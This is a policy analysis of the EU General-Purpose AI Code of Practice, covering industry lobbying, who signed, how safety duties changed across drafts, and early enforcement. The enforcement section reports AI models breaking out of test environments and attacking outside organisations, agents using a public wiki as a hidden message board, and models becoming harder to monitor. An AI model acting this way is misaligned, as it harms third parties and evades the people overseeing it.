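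Clearer wording can make a code cheaper without making it laxer. But companies did have leverage, because they could withhold their signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati complained that some people in the EU had judged the Code's success by whether large technology companies signed it. Even a critic from civil society told the Observatory that without those signatures the Code would be "a joke". Civil society groups had nothing comparable to withhold. Reporters Without Borders walked out, and others stayed because they feared that leaving would only weaken the text.

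The Commission tried to make refusing to sign the Code less attractive. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it offered signatories simpler compliance and said it would focus enforcement on whether they followed the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

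Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission to give the Code general validity without the companies' consent, perhaps in a stricter version. The Digital Omnibus has since removed that power, so the Commission will have one less threat to make when it next revises the Code.

Trade bodies were divided over the final text. CCIA said the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden" and left signatories worse off than companies that did not sign, according to Stieffatre, in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, welcomed better protection of trade secrets and more flexibility. The German association Bitkom (2025) said the Code was simpler than the early drafts and closer to the law, but complained of extensive and vaguely worded testing duties. Amazon and Google, both CCIA members, signed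 within about three weeks, so they apparently did not expect signing to leave them worse off. Their signatures do not show how much stricter a Code they would have accepted.

### Who signed and who refused

Euronews reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters and one that had signed only the safety and security chapter. The reason for the drop is unclear. No public evidence suggests that any large developer had changed its position by December.

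| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

Many other developers are absent from the list. They include Apple and Hugging Face, which were reportedly invited to the provider workshops, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

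Meta took a position early, but accounts differ on what it was. Nemitz and Oueslati write that Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign. According to the Observatory, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, which sounds more like an offer to negotiate. Meta refused to sign on 18 July, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025)).

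Meta kept lobbying after it refused to sign the Code. In early 2026, its German subsidiary was still asking for a revision of the Code and a pause in applying the AI Act, according to its entry in the register of the Deutscher Bundestag (2026). The subsidiary spent about €1.37 million on lobbying in Germany in 2024 across all subjects, roughly the average annual EU grant to the consumer organisation ANEC.

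xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that safety was not the hardest part of the Code for companies to accept. One of the Observatory's anonymous sources, who works on AI governance, said that companies had resisted external evaluation, but "it is nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". In a paper, the employers' federation BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter. Much of the evidence on lobbying over the Code therefore concerns a dispute between AI companies and publishers, and it may be a poor guide to what happened to the safety requirements.

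On copyright, companies also faced organised opponents and did not get everything they wanted. CCIA complained that the final copyright section had "worsened". This fits Olson's argument about compact groups.

Meta accepts some voluntary commitments. In September 2026, it and xAI joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI in signing a White House pact on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A pact under a self-regulatory framework gives a regulator much less to enforce than a code that the Commission uses to judge compliance with a law.

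Signatories also kept their access to the AI Office. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*, reported that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others had joined an AI Office-led task force on applying the Code. It first met on 30 January 2026, so companies will have a regular place to discuss what the Code's vaguer clauses mean.

### Pressure from Washington

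The US government also wanted less demanding European rules. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that regulation should foster AI "rather than strangle it", and President Trump threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. In April, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code. The Observatory, citing Bloomberg, says the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in applying the AI Act. After the Code came out, the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

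The dates help a little to separate the effects of this pressure from those of the companies' own lobbying. News of the letter came in late April, seven weeks after the third draft, so it is unlikely to explain changes in that draft, but it could have affected the final text. The threats in February came before both the third draft and the final text.

The Commission's priorities were also changing. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness criticised "onerous" barriers to innovation, including the AI Act, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). The Commission then abandoned a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google criticised the Code, Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden". She may have been responding to the two companies or to the US government, or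 following a policy she already supported.

The companies and the US government may also have influenced each other. The Observatory says that large technology companies "weaponised" the US administration, but offers no document linking a company to the letter about the Code. Nemitz and Oueslati say that companies refused to sign partly to show support for the administration. In either case, a company that expects the US government to retaliate against a European fine has less to lose by refusing, which gives it more leverage with the drafters. Most of the large American developers signed anyway, so any protection they expected did not outweigh their reasons for signing.

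## How the code's safety requirements changed from draft to draft

Outsiders do not know what companies said in the provider workshops, but they can compare the four published versions of the Code. Between November 2024 and July 2025, the drafters weakened the duties on discrimination, publication and staff protection, but they strengthened the duty to report serious incidents and kept the requirement for outside evaluation despite providers' objections.

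The chairs explained many of their changes in notes. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) describes what they had changed since November and sometimes who had asked for it. The third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, has similar notes. The final safety chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), has no such notes, so the reasons for the last changes are harder to establish.

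In this table, a duty is stronger if it requires more of a company or leaves it less choice. A Model Report describes how a company has applied its Safety and Security Framework to one model.

| Provision | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory risks | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Four; discrimination optional | Same four; companies must consider other types | Weaker on discrimination |
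| Outside evaluation | Required, with few details | For risks that are new or that the company lacks the expertise to assess | For all identified risks, unless a comparable model is already safely on sale | Required, with similar exceptions | Clearer, slightly stronger |
| Risk tiers | Spread over several measures | For every identified risk, on a common scale "where possible" | Measurable tiers for the four main risks; no common scale | Companies set and justify their own | Clearer, but harder to compare |
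| Model Report to the AI Office | Could be read as due before release | Due by release | Due by release | Due by release, with a short extension possible | Weaker |
| Publication | Required, with less room for redaction | Required, with commercial redactions | Only where necessary to deal with the risks | Summaries, only where necessary | Weaker |
| Incident deadlines | Few details | "Without undue delay" | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days | Stronger |
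| Staff who raise concerns | Protection, with few details | Reporting channels and protections under EU law | Separate promise not to retaliate | Non-retaliation as an example of a healthy risk culture | Weaker |

The number of commitments for the most capable models fell from 19 in December to 16 in March and 10 in July. The number is a poor measure of strictness because the drafters merged many commitments.

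They also removed the December draft's performance indicators, some of which had numerical targets. One target was for companies to repeat all evaluations relevant to the highest risk tier, and half of those relevant to lower tiers, every six months. The chairs said companies could game several of the indicators. They had a point, since a company with two weak evaluations could repeat them all more easily than a company with twenty good ones. But removing the indicators left officials with fewer figures to check.

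### Why discrimination became optional

In the December draft, every signatory had to treat five risks as systemic: large-scale cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of human oversight and large-scale illegal discrimination. Such discrimination could arise if many organisations used one biased model for high-stakes automated decisions. Google and Microsoft asked national governments, in identical words, to support making the discrimination category optional.

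The March draft did what they wanted and moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration". A company still had to assess the four remaining risks in every case. It had to assess discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose this risk at a systemic level, and only if the risk was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

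The chairs gave two reasons in their notes. They wanted the main list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they thought other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had removed. The laws they named were the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the EU's data protection law and its laws on digital services and markets.

The first reason has a sound legal basis. The Act defines a systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model does not have to be advanced to reject job applicants unfairly. The December draft already included this criterion and attributed discrimination to a model's propensities, not its capabilities. In the same draft, the AI Office noted that the lists of risks might belong in its own guidelines instead of the Code. So there were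 signs of doubt about the list nearly three months before the change, although companies could have raised objections in the earlier workshops.

The second reason is less convincing because the drafters did not apply it consistently. They kept harmful manipulation on the main list even though other EU rules also cover it, and the March draft even cited the Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices to explain that risk. A more capable model may be better at manipulating people, so the argument about capabilities explains both decisions better than the argument about other laws.

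Relying on other laws also assumes that bias is best dealt with in each product. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, responded to the March draft by comparing general-purpose models to car engines, which have their own safety standards so that regulators don't have to certify every vehicle model separately. She was defending the Code in general, but the comparison fits discrimination well. The December draft had warned that one model could pass illegal patterns of discrimination to many products built on it.

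The Digital Omnibus has since weakened the second reason further. It postponed the Act's duties on recruitment software, one of the protections the chairs were counting on, by 16 months. Data protection and anti-discrimination laws still apply.

The July text partly reversed the change. A company must now list the risks that its model could pose, starting from broad types that include risks to fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination. It must take into account past incidents and information from the AI Office, analyse the risks and decide which are systemic. A company can't ignore the risk of discrimination, but it can conclude that the risk is not systemic and do no further tests. It does not have that choice with the four specified risks.

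Google and Microsoft may well have influenced this change. The result matches their request, and the drafters did not move the other four risks. But the drafters also had a respectable legal reason, which they had begun to set out in December, and they were under political pressure for lighter rules. The texts cannot show whether discrimination would have stayed on the list if the two companies had said nothing.

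### Concessions that the chairs acknowledged

Industry influence is clearer in the changes to the publication requirement, because the chairs explained them. According to Oliver and colleagues, the chairs revised the commitment to publish Model Reports "following provider feedback" that it was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. In the December draft, they let companies redact sensitive commercial information if publishing it would bring society comparatively little benefit. They also let companies publish a shorter document, such as the model or system card that usually accompanies a release.

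In March the drafters narrowed the duty further, requiring publication only where it was necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The chairs said this brought the Code closer to the Act. They also noted that publishing such documents was already common in the industry, so the earlier duty would have added little burden for many companies. The change mainly gave those companies the freedom to publish less in future. The July text reduced the duty again, to publishing a summary.

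The providers' legal argument was reasonable, since Article 55 does not mention publication. The change was still a loss for outside researchers, because getting a Model Report from the AI Office is harder than reading one on a company's website. The notes show that the providers influenced at least the December revision, but whether this amounts to capture depends partly on how much companies continue to publish.

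Providers also worried that sending a Model Report to the AI Office before release might become a system of prior approval. In response, the December draft made the report due when the model goes on the market and only encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. The July text allows up to 15 more business days in some cases if the company sends an interim report. Officials may therefore receive the full evidence about a model after people have started using it.

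The March draft would have given the AI Office some information earlier. A company would have had to send a description of the model, its forecasts of what the model would be able to do, and its plans for tests and safeguards within four weeks of notifying the office that the model had met or would meet the systemic-risk criteria. In some cases it would have had to update this assessment during development. The July text instead provides for an assessment of the company's framework as a whole. The company must also finish its framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

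One concession may have improved safety. Under the November draft, the Model Report had to match the material the company used for its own decisions. Some respondents said this was onerous and could lead legal departments to require strict approval before staff researched a risk. The drafters dropped the requirement and instead asked companies to explain the reasoning behind their decisions. This saved the companies work, but the public also benefits when engineers can record alarming results without first consulting a lawyer.

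The change to staff protection was less obvious. The December draft restated the main duties in the EU's whistleblowing directive, such as setting up confidential reporting channels, acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months. Various stakeholders had asked for this, but others then objected that a summary might differ from the directive and create legal confusion. In March the drafters replaced the summary with a short commitment not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

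The March version was narrower, but it filled two gaps in the directive. It covered companies with fewer than 50 workers, which the directive generally does not require to set up reporting channels. It also covered information about systemic risks, whereas the directive protects people who report breaches of the law. Such a promise would more clearly protect an engineer who believes a planned release is dangerous but cannot point to a broken rule.

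The July version dropped the separate commitment and made non-retaliation one example of how a company might show a healthy risk culture under Measure 8.3. The directive still applies, so workers at large companies keep their basic legal protection, but the additional promise is much weaker. The chairs' notes do not attribute any of these changes to large developers, and the last change has no published explanation.

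### Duties that stayed or became stricter

Google objected to mandatory third-party risk assessments in a February 2025 paper to the German Finance Ministry. The drafters kept the assessments in the next draft and extended them in one respect.

The December draft required a company to get an outside assessment of a particular risk if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. This was a compromise between stakeholders who wanted mandatory testing before release and those who wanted testing to be entirely voluntary. Providers said there were too few qualified evaluators and feared that testing would become a form of prior approval.

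The March draft applied the test to the model as a whole. Suppose a new model is much better at hacking than any other on the market but no better at chemistry. Under the December draft, the company would probably have needed outsiders to assess only the cyber risk, but under the March draft it needed them to assess every systemic risk it had identified, because the model as a whole was not as safe as an existing one.

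The European Commission's March draft also defined independence more strictly, ruling out assessors who depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. If a company could not find a suitable assessor, the December draft had required only an explanation, while the March draft required the company to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

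Companies did get some relief. The March draft delayed the duty until November 2025 and let them reject assessors who would not protect trade secrets. The July text kept outside evaluation before release, with exceptions for models that are similarly safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. These exceptions could matter a great deal, since the company is the first to judge whether its model is similar to a safe one. Even so, the drafters kept an expensive duty that a large developer had asked them to remove.

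The rules on testing after release also became more specific. The December draft required companies to give outside researchers secure and "non-restrictive" access. Some stakeholders objected to that phrase, and the March draft allowed access through a programming interface. But it also required free credits for legitimate research on systemic risk, and access to versions of the model without certain safeguards, which researchers need to find out what a model can do when an attacker has removed its protections. The maximum delay a company could request before researchers published fell from 60 days in a December indicator to 30.

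Incident reporting is the clearest case of a stronger duty. In March the drafters adapted the deadlines that already applied to high-risk AI systems:

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity incident, including the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Grave harm to a person's physical integrity | 10 days |
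| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns of the incident or, in some cases, of its model's involvement. The July text kept the deadlines but redefined the ten-day category to cover deaths. The drafters also extended how long companies must keep records, from 12 months in December to 36 months in March and five years in July. They were not really overriding industry, because the chairs reported broad agreement that incident reporting was important and that its timelines needed clarifying.

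Two other duties became weaker in March and stronger again in July. The December draft required companies to reassess their models at least every six months and to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. Many stakeholders, "in particular providers", complained of paperwork. Google also opposed six-monthly reporting in its February paper. The March draft replaced the fixed schedule with updates after important changes and a yearly assessment of the framework. It also dropped the separate compliance check, though companies still had to cover compliance with the framework when they updated a Model Report.

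In July the drafters brought back the requirement that companies update the Model Reports for their most capable models every six months, with exceptions. The July text, by Samwald and colleagues, also requires every framework assessment to list each time the company departed from its framework and explain why. If this reveals a risk of further departures, the company must make a plan to prevent them.

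This happened during the months when, according to Nemitz and Oueslati, a few American companies had exclusive access to the text. If the companies had that access, they did not stop the drafters from restoring a requirement that one of the largest developers had opposed. They may have cared more about other clauses, such as those on copyright, but these changes are hard to reconcile with the view that the private stage only weakened the Code.

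### Company policies as the model for a law

Companies had influenced the Code before anyone started drafting it. Anthropic published a policy for managing the risks of its most capable models in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. These policies name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them and describe the safeguards the company will use once a model reaches a threshold. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish such policies.

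The Code's Safety and Security Framework has much the same structure. The company defines tiers of risk, matches safeguards to them and explains when it would stop developing or selling a model. The December draft cited the Seoul commitments as the model for its clause on whether outsiders such as governments have a say in these decisions. Under the second and third drafts, companies were also to consider other published frameworks when improving their own. One indicator in the December draft was whether a company's framework was as rigorous, broad and deep as those of similar providers.

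Comparing drafts cannot reveal this kind of influence, because the basic idea was already in the first draft. The case resembles that of the American air pollution rules for which companies supplied material before the agency had published a proposal.

Using company policies as a template had advantages. Companies had shown that they could write such documents, and no regulator had a better-tested alternative. The Code also made the promises in those policies harder to abandon. A company that signs must explain every change to its framework, give the AI Office an unredacted copy and answer to a regulator that can impose fines. Under a voluntary policy, it could rewrite an inconvenient threshold without legal consequences.

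The template's main weakness is that each company chooses its own thresholds. In December the drafters tried to limit this freedom by requiring tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. They deleted the phrase in March, explaining that it contradicted companies' flexibility to define tiers differently. It did, but they could have removed the contradiction by reducing the flexibility instead.

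As with the risk management standard for high-risk systems, the same model might therefore be unacceptable at one company and acceptable at another. One company might set its cyber risk limit at a model that can help an amateur carry out a known attack, while another might set it at a model that can automate attacks on the scale of a national intelligence agency. The AI Office could challenge the second company's reasoning, but it would have no common scale to cite.

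The drafters tightened the tiers in other ways. In March they required companies to make the tiers for the four main risks measurable and to explain how each tier related to a harmful outcome. They also asked for a safety margin that reflected uncertainty about whether safeguards would keep working. Companies still choose their own limits, but they have to do more to defend them than the voluntary pledges required.

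The definition of "state of the art" also shifted in industry's favour. The December draft defined state-of-the-art evaluation methods as those that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators of what a model can do. The March draft defined them as the most up-to-date methods according to "relevant industry consensus" or guidance from the AI Office. If the AI Office gives no guidance, the March wording would leave companies to set the benchmark together, and none would have much reason to agree on a test that its own models might fail. The difference may be small in practice, however, since many safety researchers work for developers.

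### How far the drafts can prove influence

A match between a request and a later draft can be misleading. In February, Google asked for the phrase "reasonable efforts" on copyright checks, and the phrase appeared in the March draft, but it was already in the title of the corresponding measure in December. The March text is therefore not evidence that the February paper changed anything. Google may have been defending wording it liked, or it may have asked for it earlier.

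The four requests traced here, including the one on copyright, had mixed results and do not suggest that the drafters accepted whatever a large company proposed. Google and Microsoft got what they wanted on discrimination. Google did not get outside assessment removed, and it won relief from six-monthly reporting but later lost much of it. Four requests are too few to calculate a success rate, and they are only the ones that are easy to trace through public documents. Successful requests are also easier to notice than failed ones.

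How the requirements appear to have changed also depends on which draft is the baseline. Compared with the December draft, the March draft looks like a retreat on risk tiers and the frequency of assessments. But the chairs had warned in December that they had written that draft quickly, expected significant changes, and might not keep every suggestion in the final Code. The November draft is no more neutral as a baseline, because the drafters had already received 427 submissions and held a workshop with providers.

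The chairs' notes help with some of these problems because they connect a change to an objection, which makes them better evidence than a similarity in wording. However, the chairs may have given the most presentable of several reasons, and "stakeholders" can mean a company, a university or a campaign group. The chairs name providers in connection with publication, the timing of reports and outside assessment, but do not name anybody in connection with discrimination.

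The last round of changes is the hardest to explain. The drafters published nothing between the March draft and the final text, so the published versions do not show whether a change was made before or after the US government's letter in April. A fourth public draft in May would have shown which changes came first, and therefore which pressures on the drafters could have caused them.

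## What the code has required in practice

Since August 2025, companies that signed the Code have had to identify and analyse the risks of each new model in the systemic-risk class, decide whether those risks are acceptable and, if they are not, add safeguards and repeat the process. Until August 2026, the Commission could not fine a company for doing this badly. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

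### Decisions that the Code leaves to the company

The final text, by Samwald and colleagues, lists the decisions a company must make and document, but mostly leaves the answers to the company.

| Decision | What the company does | What limits its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Defines the tiers and the criteria for acceptable risk | Must justify them in its framework |
| Scenarios | Chooses how many ways of causing harm to examine, and in what detail | The number and detail must be "appropriate" |
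| Tests during development | Chooses when to run lighter tests, which need not meet the Code's full rules for evaluations | Must justify the timing |
| Acceptance | Applies its own criteria and decides whether to go ahead | Must report the result to the AI Office |
| Outside evaluators | Finds and appoints them | They must be qualified and independent |
| Similarity | Judges whether a new model is as safe as an existing one | The AI Office can ask for the reasons |

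Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the European Commission could in principle find that a company kept every commitment in the Code and still broke the law. But because the Commission checks signatories mainly against the Code, officials will usually start from the criteria that the company wrote for itself.

One argument for this much freedom is that nobody yet knows where most of the limits should be. The Code also encourages companies to find cheaper methods that are at least as safe, which a fixed procedure would discourage.

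The freedom to choose evaluators is harder to defend. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason not to hold up a release, even if it is formally independent. The Commission at least has to consider such contracts when it appoints its own experts.

### A hypothetical release

Suppose an invented company, Northlake, plans to release a model called N2. Its framework calls for extra safeguards against cyberattacks once a model can solve more than 40% of a set of 50 hacking tasks. N2 solves 18 of them, or 36%, so Northlake decides the risk is acceptable. Its previous model, N1, solved 17 and has been on sale for a year without trouble. Northlake concludes that N2 is similarly safe and releases it without an outside evaluation.

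N2 could be above the limit even if Northlake filled in all its paperwork honestly. With 50 tasks, a score of 36% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The comparison with N1 is no more reliable. If N2 could really solve 44% of such tasks and N1 only 34%, N2 would still beat N1 by only one task, or not at all, nearly a quarter of the time, assuming the two sets of results are independent.

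| Claim | What the AI Office can check | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| 40% is the right limit | Can read the unredacted framework and question the reasoning, but has no common scale | Little, unless Northlake publishes the limit |
| N2 scored 36% | Can read the Model Report, demand access and repeat the test | Can test the version on sale, with its safeguards on |
| N2 is as safe as N1 | Can demand both sets of results | Almost nothing |
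| The risk is acceptable | Can challenge the decision | At most, a published summary |
| Nothing went wrong in internal tests | Depends largely on Northlake's reports | Depends on Northlake, a victim or a whistleblower |

Officials would probably learn the limit before the score. Under the Code's deadlines, they would have the framework about a week before N2 went on sale, but might not get the Model Report until the release. If they thought 40% was too high, they could object in time, but they might not be able to question the comparison with N1 until customers were already using N2.

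If N2 had scored 46%, Northlake could also have raised its limit to 50%. It would have had to explain the change to the AI Office, but the Code does not require the office to agree before the release.

### What companies have published

At least 12 AI companies had published or announced a frontier safety framework by November 2025, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Companies had already promised such documents at the Seoul summit in 2024, though the timing suggests the Code may also have contributed. The report adds that the frameworks vary in scope and detail, and that many do not explicitly link a model's capabilities to real-world harm.

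A framework that follows the Code's headings is weak evidence of what a company does, because the company could fill in most of a free template without changing any of its tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published such a template about five weeks after the Code appeared and based it mainly on the Code (METR, 2025). The template includes sample wording and a section on "similarly safe or safer models", but METR warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code.

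Company statements have the same weakness. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, just before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its practices matched the Code. References to the AI Act are not a good measure either. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Euronews, 2026) cites research in which nearly half of the companies that mentioned the Act in their governance disclosures had no legal duty to follow it.

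Under its own policy, OpenAI has committed to publishing more than the Code requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's commitment to publish, for major deployments, the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for deploying. OpenAI may redact information to protect safety or intellectual property. The drafters' decision to weaken the Code's publication duty may therefore have changed little at OpenAI so far, though the company could abandon its own commitment more easily than a duty under the Code.

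Nobody seems to have published a study of how well signatories have followed each of the Code's measures. A good one would need the Model Reports that signatories send to the AI Office, and evidence of what each company did before it signed. There is some reason for caution about compliance, because a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report* found that companies had kept earlier voluntary pledges inconsistently. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, which is also one of the more expensive things the Code covers.

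Signing the Code changes how the Commission treats a company. The Commission suggests that providers that have not signed compare their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models. The AI Office said it would initially treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

It is much less clear that signatories behave more safely. The companies that signed may have been the ones whose policies were already closest to the Code, and Meta is the only large developer that publicly refused. The membership has also changed. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 signatories in early 2026, while the Commission's list had 22 that September. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) mentions hacking incidents in both groups, involving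 models from the signatories Anthropic and OpenAI as well as from Meta.

### The first enforcement actions

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic became public just before the Commission's powers took effect. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and attacked three organisations. Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before the news came out, according to a report carried by Euronext.

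| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers take effect |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 11 September | A spokesperson says the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall models |
| By 9 October | The Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks |
| November | Reports appear of further questions to both companies |
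| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations may follow |

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the August requests. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests went to leading developers but did not name them (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

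*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that most of the requests went to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office. Companies that talk to the office regularly may therefore face fewer formal demands. Informal contact could save both sides time, because officials already have the answers, but it leaves less of a record.

The AI Office's October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on the 9th, show the limits of informal contact. The Office sent them after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews article. In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had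 changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, officials' questions covered "all instances in which models breached containment". The officials presumably did not have a complete count, since they had to ask, even though they were watching OpenAI and Anthropic more closely than any other companies.

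By 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation and said it was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported that proceedings could open in December or slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The AI Act may not cover the two incidents, because both happened during tests and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code somewhat supports that argument, because signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act's scope, so a court might decide that the Commission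 cannot enforce that promise.

A smaller episode shows how hard it is for outsiders to check whether a company met a reporting deadline. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission said the company had filed an incident report. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. The Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days. The Commission's spokesperson would not say when the report had arrived, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI was late. The public also cannot tell whether the episode was serious enough for the deadlines to apply.

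Formal powers seem to have improved the EU's access to models. In the spring, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic faced pressure to provide its Claude Mythos model, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission said then that it would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began in August. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing advanced models from both companies. Anthropic may have agreed for other reasons, including the publicity about its own incident.

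### Self-declarations and the people who check them

In November 2026, three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the leaders of the EU's member states. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify what providers declare, such as how much computing power they used and what their evaluations found. They also urged the Commission to use all its powers if necessary, including fining providers and removing models from the market.

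The letter is right about the Code, as the Northlake example suggests. It was written by people who have campaigned for strict rules since the drafting, but anyone can check its point against the Code's text. The point is less true of the Act as a whole, because the Commission can run its own tests and can fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information. A false declaration is therefore risky if someone can notice it.

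Examining Model Reports closely takes staff, and the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people in autumn 2026, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter had called for 100 when the Code came out. Their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also warned that it was "nobody's job" at the office to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 providers and feared that the unchanged computing threshold would soon bring in hundreds of models. A unit of 40 could probably examine a few Model Reports closely, but not hundreds.

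### Who interprets the Code now

Companies' most regular access is through the signatories' taskforce, which held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, less than six months after its first. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the meeting discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in company frameworks. These clauses cover what a company may do when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model, including whether it may go further with its own model.

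If companies read such a clause generously, it could undo much of a framework, because a company's limit would then depend on its least careful rival. The AI Office said companies should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This could be a concession, since the office accepted some use of the clauses, or a restriction on companies that wanted more freedom. The published summary does not show what the office thought beforehand or what any company asked for.

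The AI Office can also settle such points itself. The Code requires companies to interpret the safety chapter in accordance with the office's guidance, so a short guidance note could tighten or loosen a vague clause without a new round of drafting.

Independent experts now have a formal role through the scientific panel, whose members the Commission appointed in a personal capacity in June 2026. They contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, and are planning work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If the panel says which tests are good enough, a company will find it harder to defend a weak test as the state of the art. The panel first met in person only in November, so there is no record yet of the office following its advice against companies' wishes.

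Studies published by the Commission are another route. The October 2026 study of Commitment 8 relies partly on two principles of EU law that can conflict. Proportionality counts against burdens that go further than necessary, while *effet utile* favours the reading that makes a rule work in practice. The study isn't binding, but how it weighs the two principles could still affect how many people a company assigns to a task, and that effect would look like a legal clarification.

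Companies will regain some leverage when the Code changes. The AI Office has promised a review at least every two years, so the first is due by mid-2027 if the period runs from publication. The Office will invite signatories to sign the new version, and they may withdraw at any time. If it wants to keep every signature, it would again have to consider the company most willing to leave. The chairs had proposed emergency updates that could take effect immediately in exceptional cases, but the Commission has said only that it may propose a "streamlined process".

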